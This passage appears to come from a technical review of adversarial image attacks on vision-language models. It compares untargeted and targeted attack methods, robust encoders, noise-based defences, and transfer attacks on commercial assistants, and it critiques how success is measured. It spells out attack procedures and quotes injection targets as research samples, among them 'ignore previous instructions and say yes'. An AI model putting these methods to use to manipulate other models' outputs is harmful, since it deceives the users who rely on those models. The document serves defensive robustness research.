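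Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, built the attack that later studies of this kind have reused. They needed it to test their own defence, FARE, a version of CLIP's image encoder that they had trained further on adversarial images. For each training image *x*, they used projected gradient descent to look for the altered version *z* whose encoding φ(*z*) was farthest from the original encoder's output for the clean image. They then trained the new encoder to reduce that distance:

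$$L=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{original}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

For clean images, the new encoder produces output close to CLIP's, so it can replace CLIP in LLaVA without retraining the language model. The extra training took about 0.2 per cent of the computing used to train CLIP.

To attack a model's captions, Schlarmann and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Choose one of the five reference captions and run 100 rounds of APGD, the self-tuning version of projected gradient descent, to make that caption less likely. Use half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 and is faster.
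2. Let the model caption the altered image, and compute CIDEr. If the score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k, count the image as broken and stop attacking it.
3. Repeat with the next reference caption on the images that remain, until all five have had a turn.
4. For the images that still score well, return to the reference caption that led to the lowest score. Start from the perturbation already found and attack again at single precision (32 bits).

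Both thresholds are less than a tenth of LLaVA's score on clean images. For questions, the attack uses the five most common human answers and stops only when the accuracy reaches 0. It then adds two targeted attacks at single precision, one towards the answer "Maybe" and one towards "Word". (On TextVQA, "Word" made no further difference, so they left it out.)

The attack needs several references because each run of APGD works against only one wording. A run can make "A truck parked next to a bridge" very unlikely by pushing the model towards "A large truck beside a bridge", which may be almost identical to another reference and so score well. Similarly, when the model answers a question, pushing it away from "red" may just make it say "maroon". An attack that instead pulls the model towards "Maybe" or "Word" nearly always produces a wrong answer, because those answers are almost never correct.

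As with a classifier, each image is then given its lowest score across all attacks. Suppose that an attack on the first reference answer leaves three images with scores of 5, 80 and 60, and an attack on the second reference answer leaves the second and third images with 70 and 8. The average after the first attack alone is about 48, while the lowest scores for each image are 5, 70 and 8, which average about 28.

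Schlarmann and colleagues compared their ensemble with an earlier single attack on 200 images from each dataset, using OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model. On COCO at 4/255, the model with the FARE encoder scored 55.6 under the earlier attack and 21.7 under the ensemble. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, it scored 2.9 and 1.1. A weak attack is therefore enough to show that an undefended model is not robust, but it can more than double the apparent robustness of a defended one. The ensemble took 40 minutes instead of just over five hours, because it stops attacking an image once an attack has succeeded.

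### Clean and attacked scores

LLaVA-1.5 with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 115.5 on clean COCO images, but only 4.0 at 2/255 and 3.1 at 4/255 under the attack ensemble. With FARE, it scored 102.4 on clean images, 57.1 at 2/255 and 40.9 at 4/255. On VQAv2, the attacks at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 74.5 per cent to zero with CLIP and from 68.3 to 30.5 per cent with FARE.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, trained a similar encoder but compared the encodings of clean and altered images by the angle between them instead of the distance. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, used a method that requires more computation. They took very large image encoders that other researchers had trained on adversarial images, first with web-scale images and captions and then with ImageNet. They then trained LLaVA's connector and language model with these encoders so that the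 language model could adapt to them.

The attack ensemble was also run on all four encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO and accuracy for TextVQA. It includes the versions of FARE and Sim-CLIP trained at 4/255 and the larger of the two Robust-LLaVA models.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
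| CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4% | 15.1% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 24.9% | 14.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Robust-LLaVA | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3% | 18.1% | 14.5% | 10.2% |

On COCO, Robust-LLaVA has by far the highest score at every attack budget. It also scores highest on TextVQA under attack, but without an attack its accuracy there is only a little over half of CLIP's. Robust encoders seem to discard some of the fine detail needed to read small text. FARE is considerably more accurate than Robust-LLaVA on clean TextVQA images but loses more accuracy under attack.

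Sim-CLIP does no better than FARE overall in this table, although it beats FARE on VQAv2 at 4/255, by 31.9 per cent to 28.9. (With 500 questions, chance alone can easily move such a figure by about two points.) Hossain and Imteaj's own results for COCO at 4/255 are very different, with 90.3 for Sim-CLIP and 83.5 for FARE. They don't describe the untargeted attack they used, but it was probably weak, since even a single run of APGD, without the rest of the ensemble, brought FARE down to 61.1 in tests by Malik and colleagues. The LLaVA models are not identical across the papers, and neither are FARE's scores on clean images, but those scores differ much less than the scores under attack.

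### What an attacked score can establish

As with a classifier, the score under attack is an upper bound on the model's worst-case score. At 4/255, the worst altered images would give FARE an average of 35.1 or less. This guarantee is the main reason to prefer these tests when a model's weights are public.

The guarantee applies to the score, not to whether the replies are true. A fall in CIDEr from 117 to 35 could mean that 70 per cent of the captions have become nonsense and the rest are intact, or that every caption is still partly right but has lost most of the phrases that matched the references. Some of the captions may be true but unusually worded. Since the ensemble stops attacking a COCO image once its caption scores below 10, a true caption worded differently from the references can end the search as easily as a false one.

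The published examples suggest that many of the failures are real. Malik and colleagues show a photograph that Robust-LLaVA describes, with and without an attack, as a woman sitting on a surfboard in the ocean. With FARE, the model describes the attacked version as a black cat sitting on a table. CIDEr would rightly treat that caption as a failure. But researchers choose examples like this to make a point, and the average score doesn't show how many of the other failures are as clear.

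The score also doesn't measure how much control the attacker has. The ensemble counts "cat" and meaningless text as equally good results, even though neither would satisfy an attacker who wanted to insert a web address.

### More adversarial training

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested encoders from the same family as Robust-LLaVA's but without the final ImageNet stage. Their main model, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder. They also retrained FARE at a higher image resolution for a fair comparison. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question datasets at 8/255. "One attack" means a single run of APGD against one reference.

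| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | One attack | Ensemble | Answers, clean | One attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H (with ImageNet stage) | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on adversarial images | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

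Under the ensemble attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 points of answer accuracy, the large gains that Malik and colleagues highlight. It also does better than FARE on clean images. Even so, the attack removes more than half of AdvXLCLIP-L's captioning score and half of its answer accuracy.

The choice of attack can change which defence looks best. FARE and AdvXL-H score almost the same on question answering under a single attack, at 25.9 and 25.8 per cent, but AdvXL-H scores seven points higher under the ensemble of attacks. A researcher who used only the first attack would have concluded that the extra training did not help with question answering.

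Adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA helped only when the encoder was already robust. It added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 points of answer accuracy with AdvXLCLIP-L. With ordinary CLIP, the clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still collapsed under the ensemble. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also combined large-scale adversarial pre-training with adversarial training of LLaVA. It too reports much higher robustness than with FARE, and that adversarially training LLaVA helped most against large perturbations.

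Adding a robust encoder next to a fragile one doesn't protect the model. In a 2025 test, LLaVA with both Robust-LLaVA's encoder and ordinary CLIP scored 18.1 on COCO under a single attack at 4/255, compared with 93.2 with the robust encoder alone. An attacker who has the whole system's gradients can exploit the weaker encoder.

### Random changes to the image

A defence that needs much less compute leaves the model unchanged and adds random noise to every input image. Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and hardly changed its scores on clean images.

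They attribute this to the fragility of adversarial images. Noise moves CLIP's encoding of a clean photograph only slightly, but it moves the encoding of an adversarial image a long way, mostly back towards the clean one. The cosine similarity between the adversarial and clean encodings rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise. With their most robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to increase it.

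In the basic version of this test, the attacker has LLaVA's weights but doesn't know about the noise. This is closer to a transfer attack than a white-box one, and such tests can greatly overstate robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and showed them to LLaVA with FARE, which scored 105.3 on COCO at 4/255, about as well as on clean images. LLaVA with FARE scored only 40.9 on images computed against FARE itself.

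An attacker who knows about the noise can average the loss over many noisy copies of the image, as attackers did against randomised classifier defences. Malik and colleagues built this averaging into their ensemble, with a range of noise that covered what the defence used, and found that the defence still helped substantially. But they write that the improvement doesn't extend to attackers who have full access and adapt completely, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who lack that knowledge.

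*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) shows more clearly what adaptation can do. Its defence smooths the image slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it, choosing the operations and settings at random for each image. LLaVA's encoder cuts an image into square patches 14 pixels wide, and an adversarial perturbation depends on exactly where each pixel falls within its patch. In one example, shifting the attacked image by three pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels did not, since that moves every patch over by one place and leaves its contents intact.

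SmoothShift works very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it. On COCO at 4/255, it raises LLaVA's score from 14.95 to 101.94 and lowers the clean score by less than one point. Chen and colleagues list Robust-LLaVA at 76.54 in the same table, but the comparison favours SmoothShift. Robust-LLaVA's score almost exactly matches the 76.59 that its designers obtained using the model's own gradients, whereas SmoothShift was tested on images built to attack a model without it. The gap is wider at 32/255, where SmoothShift scores 61.88 and Robust-LLaVA 2.28. An attack that took SmoothShift into account should do far more damage with perturbations that large.

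Their attack seems relatively weak even against undefended LLaVA, which still scores 14.95 on COCO. The full ensemble lowers that score to between 3 and 4 at the same budget.

Other researchers have also begun to test random defences against adapted attackers. *PDA* (2026) defends LLaVA by randomly rephrasing and splitting up the question, and tests this defence with an attack that averages over the random choices. *T-VSS* (2026), which protects CLIP classifiers with 63 randomly altered copies of each image, treats adapted attacks as a limitation. Averaging can even help an attacker who lacks the model's weights. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), averaging raised the success of two of three transfer attacks against JPEG compression, blurring and a dedicated defence on all four models tested.

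Chen and colleagues ran their own adapted attack on TextVQA. They computed exact gradients through most of the smoothing and shifting, approximated the one step that has no usable gradient, and averaged over randomly chosen settings. This attack partly got around the defence. At 4/255, the defended model's accuracy was between 42.4 per cent, its score against the unaware attacker, and 10.9 per cent, the score with no defence. Accuracy generally kept falling as they averaged over more settings, so an attacker who averaged over even more would probably lower it further.

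## Experiments that compare untargeted and targeted success

Researchers distinguish disruption, where the model's reply differs from its reply to the unaltered image, from injection, where the reply contains text or a meaning that the attacker chose. A fall in CIDEr can result from either, so it doesn't show whether the attacker controlled the new caption. Studies that measure both outcomes usually find disruption far easier, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how they count successes.

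### The two goals as formulas

Both goals use the same cross-entropy loss, added up over the tokens of a reply. Write it as $L(x,p,y)$ for image *x*, prompt *p* and reply *y*. An untargeted attack looks for the perturbation that makes the correct reply *y* least likely, and a targeted attack for the one that makes the attacker's own text $\hat y$ most likely:

$$\text{untargeted: }\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,p,\,y)\qquad\qquad \text{targeted: }\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,p,\,\hat y)$$

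An attacker can use the targeted loss to tell when the attack has worked. With natural logarithms, a loss below 0.69 means that the model gives the whole target text a probability above one half. Each token in the target must then also have a probability above one half, because multiplying probabilities never makes them larger. A model that always picks the most probable token will therefore write the target word for word. A high untargeted loss doesn't guarantee success, because the loss can also grow when the model only rewords a correct reply.

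The number of tokens involved may also explain why injection is harder. Injecting an eight-token phrase requires the attacker to make the right token the most likely one at eight steps in a row. Changing a single token, such as "truck" to "cat", can be enough to disrupt a caption, with the model continuing from there.

A targeted attack can be counted as successful if the reply contains the target verbatim, if it expresses the target's meaning in any words, or if it shares the target's theme. Each looser criterion also counts the replies that meet the stricter ones, so on the same replies the theme rate can't be lower than the verbatim rate.

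### A ruined caption needs fewer steps than a chosen one

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, ran untargeted and targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo. They considered an honest user who sees an image that a third party has altered. The change had to go unnoticed, so they used perturbation budgets of only 1/255 and 4/255.

One experiment used APGD to attack 100 COCO photographs with a perturbation bound of 1/255, varying the number of rounds. It measured the untargeted attack by CIDEr score and the targeted attack by the share of replies that contained the exact target caption.

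| Rounds of APGD | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on unaltered photographs in a larger sample. Ten rounds of attack cut the score by more than half, but no targeted attack had succeeded by then. A longer attack succeeds on most images, so an evaluator who stopped at ten rounds would have wrongly concluded that nobody could inject text into this model at 1/255.

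The two columns use different units, so they don't show how many captions were wrong after ten rounds. As a baseline for the low scores, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among 1,000 photographs and scored them against the wrong images, which gave about 3. The model still scored slightly above that after 5,000 rounds at 1/255, but 500 rounds at 4/255 lowered its score to 1.7.

In their examples, a perturbation of size 1/255 changed a caption from a herd of horses in a field to a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, the model described a photograph of giraffes by repeating "spider web". Both captions are completely wrong, but the attacker didn't choose what either one said.

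Success depended heavily on the length of the target. The next table shows success after 500 rounds, the most that was feasible on larger samples.

| Target caption | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

Some of the captions that failed to match the longer sentence came close to it. At 1/255, 4 per cent of captions matched exactly, but the BLEU-4 score, which measures shared phrases of up to four words, was 10.0 out of 100. The exact matches alone could not account for that score, so a looser criterion would have given a higher success rate.

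OpenFlamingo can also take example images with captions before the image it has to describe. With four examples and a limit of 1/255 on the change to each pixel, an attacker who could alter all five images made the model output the password message 86.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 per cent for an attacker who could alter only the last image. The first attacker had five times as many pixels to alter.

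### Targeted attacks on robust encoders

These results are for a model with no defence. Hossain and Imteaj tried targeted attacks on LLaVA with several adversarially trained image encoders, including FARE, their own Sim-CLIP, and TeCoA, an older method that trains on text as well as images. They attacked 20 images at 4/255 for each of five target texts, including a false claim about Covid vaccines and an invitation to visit a website.

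For each model, the table gives the number of successes out of 100 for the targeted attack, the average CIDEr score under that attack, and the COCO score under an untargeted attack with the same budget.

| Encoder (training budget) | Targeted successes | CIDEr, targeted attack | CIDEr, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (none) | 100 | 0 | 13.5 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 5 | 15.3 | 73.5 |
| FARE (2/255) | 3 | 23.5 | 86.4 |
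| Sim-CLIP (2/255) | 1 | 45.3 | 93.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 0 | 64.4 | 75.6 |
| FARE (4/255) | 0 | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| Sim-CLIP (4/255) | 0 | 84.7 | 90.3 |

Hossain and Imteaj describe the last three encoders as completely robust to targeted attack, but zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent, even if the attempts are independent. They don't say how many rounds the attack ran. The attack ran long enough to break ordinary CLIP every time, but a robust encoder may take many more rounds to break.

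The targeted attack on the weaker version of FARE failed 97 times out of 100, yet the CIDEr columns show that it left an average caption score of 23.5, while the untargeted attack, which was designed to ruin captions, left 86.4. A good untargeted search should do at least as much damage as a targeted one with the same budget, because it can use any perturbation that the targeted search can. The two columns come from different samples of images, but a gap this large is further evidence that the untargeted attack was weak. The low score under the targeted attack also shows that an attack can ruin a caption without producing its target text.

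Malik and colleagues ran APGD for far more iterations, 10,000 in all. They used 25 COCO photographs and three target outputs: a web address, a request to reset a password, and an insult followed by a refusal to answer. With ordinary CLIP, the attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. FARE partly resisted them at 4/255, but Malik and colleagues describe the attacks at 8/255 as "largely successful".

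This doesn't contradict the zero targeted success against FARE at 4/255, because the budget here was twice as large and exceeded the one used in FARE's training, and the targets and image resolution also differed. But FARE's complete robustness holds only for one budget and one attack of unknown length.

LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the targeted attacks at both budgets. It also clearly beat FARE in the untargeted tests, although the attack ensemble still removed more than half of its captioning score at 8/255. The model probably resisted the targeted attacks because a robust encoder limits how far a small perturbation can move the image's encoding. The attacker can still move the encoding away from "a truck by a bridge", but not far enough to make the model write a particular web address.

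### Targeted success and half credit

The experiments so far gave the attacker the model's weights. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, studied transfer attacks instead. Their attack moves an image's CLIP encoding towards that of a target image and caption, and away from that of the original. It captions the altered image again at every step so that the text part of the encoding reflects the current image. They ran 100 steps at 8/255 on ImageNet photographs, each paired with a random COCO caption as the target.

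They asked GPT-4 to sort the replies into three groups. A reply scored 1 if it matched the target, 0.5 if it matched neither the target nor the original description (which they call "fooled only"), and 0 otherwise. They published the average score as the targeted success rate, alongside the share of replies that scored 1 or 0.5.

Half credit makes the targeted rate hard to interpret. An attack that fooled the model every time but never produced the target would get a targeted success rate of 50 per cent. Fortunately, the two published numbers are enough to undo this. If *a* is the share of replies that match the target and *b* the share that are fooled only, then

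$$\text{Target}=a+\tfrac{1}{2}b,\qquad \text{Fool}=a+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=2\times\text{Target}-\text{Fool}.$$

The last two columns of the table apply this to their attack.

| Attacked model | Published "Target" | Published "Fool" | Matches the target | Fooled only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 2.2% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 9.4% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% | 19.4% |
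| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% | 24.0% |

The correction has a small or moderate effect on the results for the first three models, which are smaller than LLaVA, but it removes nearly all of the targeted success reported for LLaVA. For the smaller LLaVA, the untargeted success rate is twice the targeted rate in the published figures and nearly fifty times the targeted rate after correction.

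Xie and colleagues also used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar each reply was to the target text, and the results support the correction. On the smaller LLaVA, the average similarity was 44.6 out of 100 for unaltered images, whose replies have nothing to do with the target, and only 48.7 after the attack. On ViECap, it rose from 44.2 to 82.3. Increasing the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 raised the LLaVA average only to 49.3, so the small budget wasn't the main obstacle.

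They didn't report the judge's verdicts on unaltered images, so some of the replies counted as successful attacks might be ordinary replies that the judge rejected. There can't be many of these on LLaVA, because the weakest of the five attacks they compared fooled the larger version only 1.5 per cent of the time, and the judge should reject replies to unaltered images no more often than that.

### Disruption and injection in VisInject

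Liu and Lao designed *VisInject* to directly measure the gap between disruption and injection. They argue that many reported attack success rates of 60 to 80 per cent mix the two, and that readers mistake disruption for injection.

Their attack has two stages. In the first, they optimise one image against two, three or four open models at once, so that the models answer any question with a chosen phrase. This image doesn't have to look like anything. The second stage uses AnyAttack, an existing network that turns the features of one image into faint noise for another. The network takes the CLIP encoding of the first-stage image and produces a perturbation within 16/255, which they add to an ordinary photograph or screenshot.

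They used seven phrases, including "visit www.example.com", "tell me your card number" and "ignore previous instructions and say yes". They combined these with seven images and put 15 harmless questions to every model in each group of two, three or four. That makes 7 × 7 × (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs of replies, each with one reply to the clean image and one to the attacked image.

The experiments measured disruption in two ways. A program computed the similarity of the two replies as twice the number of matching characters divided by their combined length, and counted the pair as disrupted if the similarity was below 0.85. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also rated how much the content had changed, and only a substantial or complete change counted as disruption. The same model graded injection.

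| Model | Pairs | Disrupted, by text difference | Disrupted, by judge | Any target-related content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% |
| BLIP-2-OPT-2.7B | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000% |
| All four | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.756% |
| All except BLIP-2 | 4,410 | 99.5% | 70.0% | 1.13% |

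Only 50 of the 6,615 pairs had a reply with any content related to the target. Of these replies, 31 shared just the target's theme, 17 contained something of the same kind as the target, and two (0.030 per cent of all pairs) contained the target nearly word for word.

Liu and Lao say disruption was roughly 90 times as common as injection, but they apply that number to both measures of disruption. Measured by text difference, the ratio is 66.4 / 0.756, or about 88. Measured by the judge, it is 46.6 / 0.756, or about 62. If only the two near-verbatim replies count as injections, the text-difference ratio rises to about 2,200. Disruption was far more common in every case, but the size of the gap depends on how disruption and injection are measured.

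#### The model that never changed its answer

The overall disruption rate of 66.4 per cent describes none of the four models. Three of them changed their wording almost every time and BLIP-2 never did, and BLIP-2 supplies exactly a third of the pairs. The average would have been 50 per cent if BLIP-2 had supplied half of them. (Leaving it out hardly changes the 90-fold ratio, since it adds nothing to either count.)

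BLIP-2's score of zero isn't evidence of robustness. According to Liu and Lao's appendix, the model repeats the question back for both clean and attacked images, so it would show no disruption even if the attacker replaced the photograph with a black square. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may be protected because it compresses each image into 32 summary vectors before the language model receives it, which might filter out the perturbation, but the repetition is a simpler explanation.

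The same problem undermines another finding. Disruption rose from 50.0 to 66.2 to 74.7 per cent as they optimised the attack against two, three and four models, and they conclude that using more models makes the attack more disruptive. But BLIP-2 was in every group, and its share of the pairs fell from a half to a third to a quarter. If BLIP-2 never changed its answer and every other model always did, its falling share alone would produce rates of 50, 66.7 and 75 per cent.

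#### Missing control with harmless noise

The models always picked the most probable token, so the differences between replies don't come from random sampling. They could still come from ordinary sensitivity to noise. If any small change to the image makes a model choose a different word early in its reply, the rest of the wording may change too, and the similarity can easily fall below 0.85 without the model making an error.

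Liu and Lao don't report a control that added random noise of the same size to each image and scored the replies in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the 99.5 per cent is due to the attack. The judge's lower figure of 70.0 per cent is a better guide to changes in meaning. On Qwen2-VL-2B, for instance, the program counted every reply as disrupted, while the judge counted only 56.2 per cent. However, the judge was told which reply came from the attacked image, which may have biased it towards finding damage.

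Injection needs a control too, because a target phrase can appear by chance. Both near-verbatim successes involved the same screenshot of computer code. Qwen2.5-VL-3B described it as a web browser and transcribed the address "http://www.example.com". The published excerpt doesn't include the word "visit", and example.com is the usual placeholder address in technical writing. A model that misidentified blurred code as a web page might well output that address without an attack.

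The card-number attack on a scanned bill raises the same question. DeepSeek-VL called the bill a payment receipt and invented an account number and a bank name. The judge counted this as a partial success, but receipts often have account numbers. One way to check is to count how often account numbers appear when the same bill is given the perturbation for one of the other six phrases. If they appear just as often, the chosen target made no difference.

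Liu and Lao also report that injections cluster on screenshots and documents. This is true of the strongest examples but not of all 50 injections. Their per-image rates work out to 29 injections on four screenshots and documents and 21 on three photographs, or about seven per image in both groups. The screenshot of a chat had none.

#### The judge and the lossy second stage

To check the judge, Liu and Lao compared its verdicts on 110 pairs with those of Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, which they call a "human labeller". The two agreed fairly well on injection, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that the two models classified the replies similarly, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with either.

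DeepSeek was stricter than Claude in judging injections. It missed two of the three partial successes that Claude found and two of the six weak ones, and it never reported an injection that Claude had rejected. Such errors can't explain the gap between untargeted and targeted success, because even if the judge missed two of every three injections in the whole dataset, the true injection rate would be only about 2.3 per cent.

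The second stage of the attack matters much more. AnyAttack's network learned to turn the content of pictures into noise, with no training to preserve the exact wording of a phrase. Liu and Lao acknowledge that it loses detail. In one case the target was a support address at "fakecorp.com", but the model produced a different company's email address. They didn't test the first-stage images separately, so they can't say how often the phrase survived the first stage.

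The low injection rate therefore measures this two-stage attack and is only weak evidence of how hard the models are to control. Schlarmann and Hein optimised each photograph directly and got their short password message every time at 4/255, a quarter of the budget in *VisInject*. The two studies used different models, but an attacker with a model's weights has no reason to use an intermediate stage that garbles the target phrase.

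### Which goal matters to which attacker

Some attackers only need the model's description to be wrong in any way, such as someone trying to get a banned picture past an automated moderator or to sabotage a captioning tool that blind people rely on. A model that resists every targeted attack can still fail its users in both cases. However, a measure that counts harmless rewording as an error will exaggerate this threat.

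A fraudster who wants users to visit a website needs the model to output the exact address, so only verbatim success counts. A propagandist can accept different wording if the meaning is the same. Output that only shares a theme with the target, such as a caption that mentions a president when the target claims that an election was stolen, is of little use to either of them.

With a classifier, targeted success can never exceed untargeted success. The same is true of the groups in *Chain of Attack*, because Xie and colleagues count every reply that matches the target as fooled. Targeted success can exceed untargeted success when a study uses separate criteria for the two goals.

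Suppose a model describes a photograph correctly in 150 characters, and an attack makes it add " visit www.example.com" at the end. The injection succeeds completely, but the original reply has 150 characters, the new one has 172, and they share 150, so their similarity is (2 × 150)/(150 + 172), or 0.93. *VisInject* uses a threshold of 0.85, so its program would count the reply as undisturbed. An attack that did this every time would have an injection rate of 100 per cent and a disruption rate of zero. A low disruption rate therefore can't rule out injection, and the high disruption rates in *VisInject* didn't imply it.

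## Transfer tests on commercial assistants

Researchers test the assistants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with transfer attacks, usually computed on open image encoders such as CLIP. They might alter a photograph of a snail until the open encoders represent it almost as they would a photograph of a child eating cake. If the assistant's own encoder works similarly, the assistant will describe a child with a cake.

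A commercial assistant returns only text, so researchers have no loss or probabilities to show how close a failed attack came to succeeding. The result depends entirely on how they judge the reply. Success criteria have changed several times since 2023, and the same attack on the same assistant can now have a success rate of 13 per cent or 95 per cent, depending on the criterion.

### Similarity to the target text

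In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues tried this kind of test on six open models, which they treated as closed. They gave each ImageNet photograph a random COCO caption as its target and used an image generator to turn that caption into a target picture. The perturbation budget was 8/255. They then asked each model what the image contained and measured the cosine similarity between the reply and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

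| Model | Unaltered image | Transfer attack | Transfer attack plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

As in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the baseline is about 0.4, which here is the score of replies to unaltered images. The transfer attack therefore had almost no effect on LLaVA, which scored 0.400.

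Zhao, Pang and colleagues describe their success rate as surprisingly high, but they set no threshold for success. An average similarity score, like an average CIDEr score, doesn't show how many replies matched the target.

For the last column, the attacker queried the model repeatedly and adjusted the image to make the reply more similar to the target text. The test then measured the same kind of similarity, so some of the gain may come from wording that text encoders happen to score highly.

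### The main object in Bard's replies

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, used a much simpler criterion. They altered 100 photographs by up to 16/255 and asked Bard, Google's assistant at the time, to describe them. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong. Invented details and mistakes about colour, number or background didn't count. This rule avoids counting harmless rewording as a successful attack, but someone has to read each reply and decide what the main object is.

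They also showed the images to three other assistants and reported how often each refused to answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Assistant | Wrong, no attack | Wrong, attacked | Refused, attacked | Wrong, as share of answers | Wrong or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% | 23% | 27% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
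| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% | 86% | 86% |

Bard is the most robust of the four assistants whether refusals count as failed or successful attacks. Bing Chat looks much more robust than GPT-4V if refusals count as failed attacks, but less robust if they count as successes. Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's higher attack success rate under the first count to its vague descriptions of images that Bing Chat would have refused to describe.

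The no-attack column shows that the assistants almost never misidentified the main object. Few later studies of closed assistants include this control.

The choice of surrogates also mattered. In a smaller test on 20 images, attacks computed on a single encoder fooled Bard 5 per cent of the time for one encoder and never for the other two. An attack computed on all three together fooled it 20 per cent of the time. Each image accounts for five percentage points, so these figures are rough.

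Another version of the attack altered images to push open vision-language models towards a chosen sentence. When given these images, Bard got the main object wrong 10 per cent of the time. Although this attack was targeted, Dong and colleagues counted any wrong object as a success and don't report how often Bard produced the chosen sentence.

For Bard's face detector, which blocked photographs of people, the paper used a third criterion and counted any description as a success. The success rates on two sets of portraits were 4 and 8 per cent at 16/255, and 7 and 38 per cent at 32/255. The paper gives no rate for unaltered portraits, so some of these faces might have got past the detector without any attack.

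### M-Attack's two scores

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, objected that "main object" has no clear definition and leaves too much to the judgment of whoever reads the replies. To test their targeted attack, M-Attack, they paired 100 source photographs with 100 target images, altered the sources by up to 16/255, and scored the replies in two ways.

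For the keyword matching rate, people write a few keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then looks for each keyword in the assistant's description of the attacked image, and it accepts synonyms, such as "chew" for "bite". The rate at threshold *t* is the share of images whose description matches at least that fraction of the keywords:

$$\text{KMR}_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\text{keywords matched}_i}{\text{keywords listed}_i}\ \ge\ t\right],\qquad t\in\{0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1.0\}$$

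Li and colleagues describe the three thresholds as matching at least one keyword, over half of them, and all of them. How strict each threshold is depends on how many keywords the target has. If a target has two keywords, one match is exactly half and passes the first two thresholds. If it has only one, a single match passes all three.

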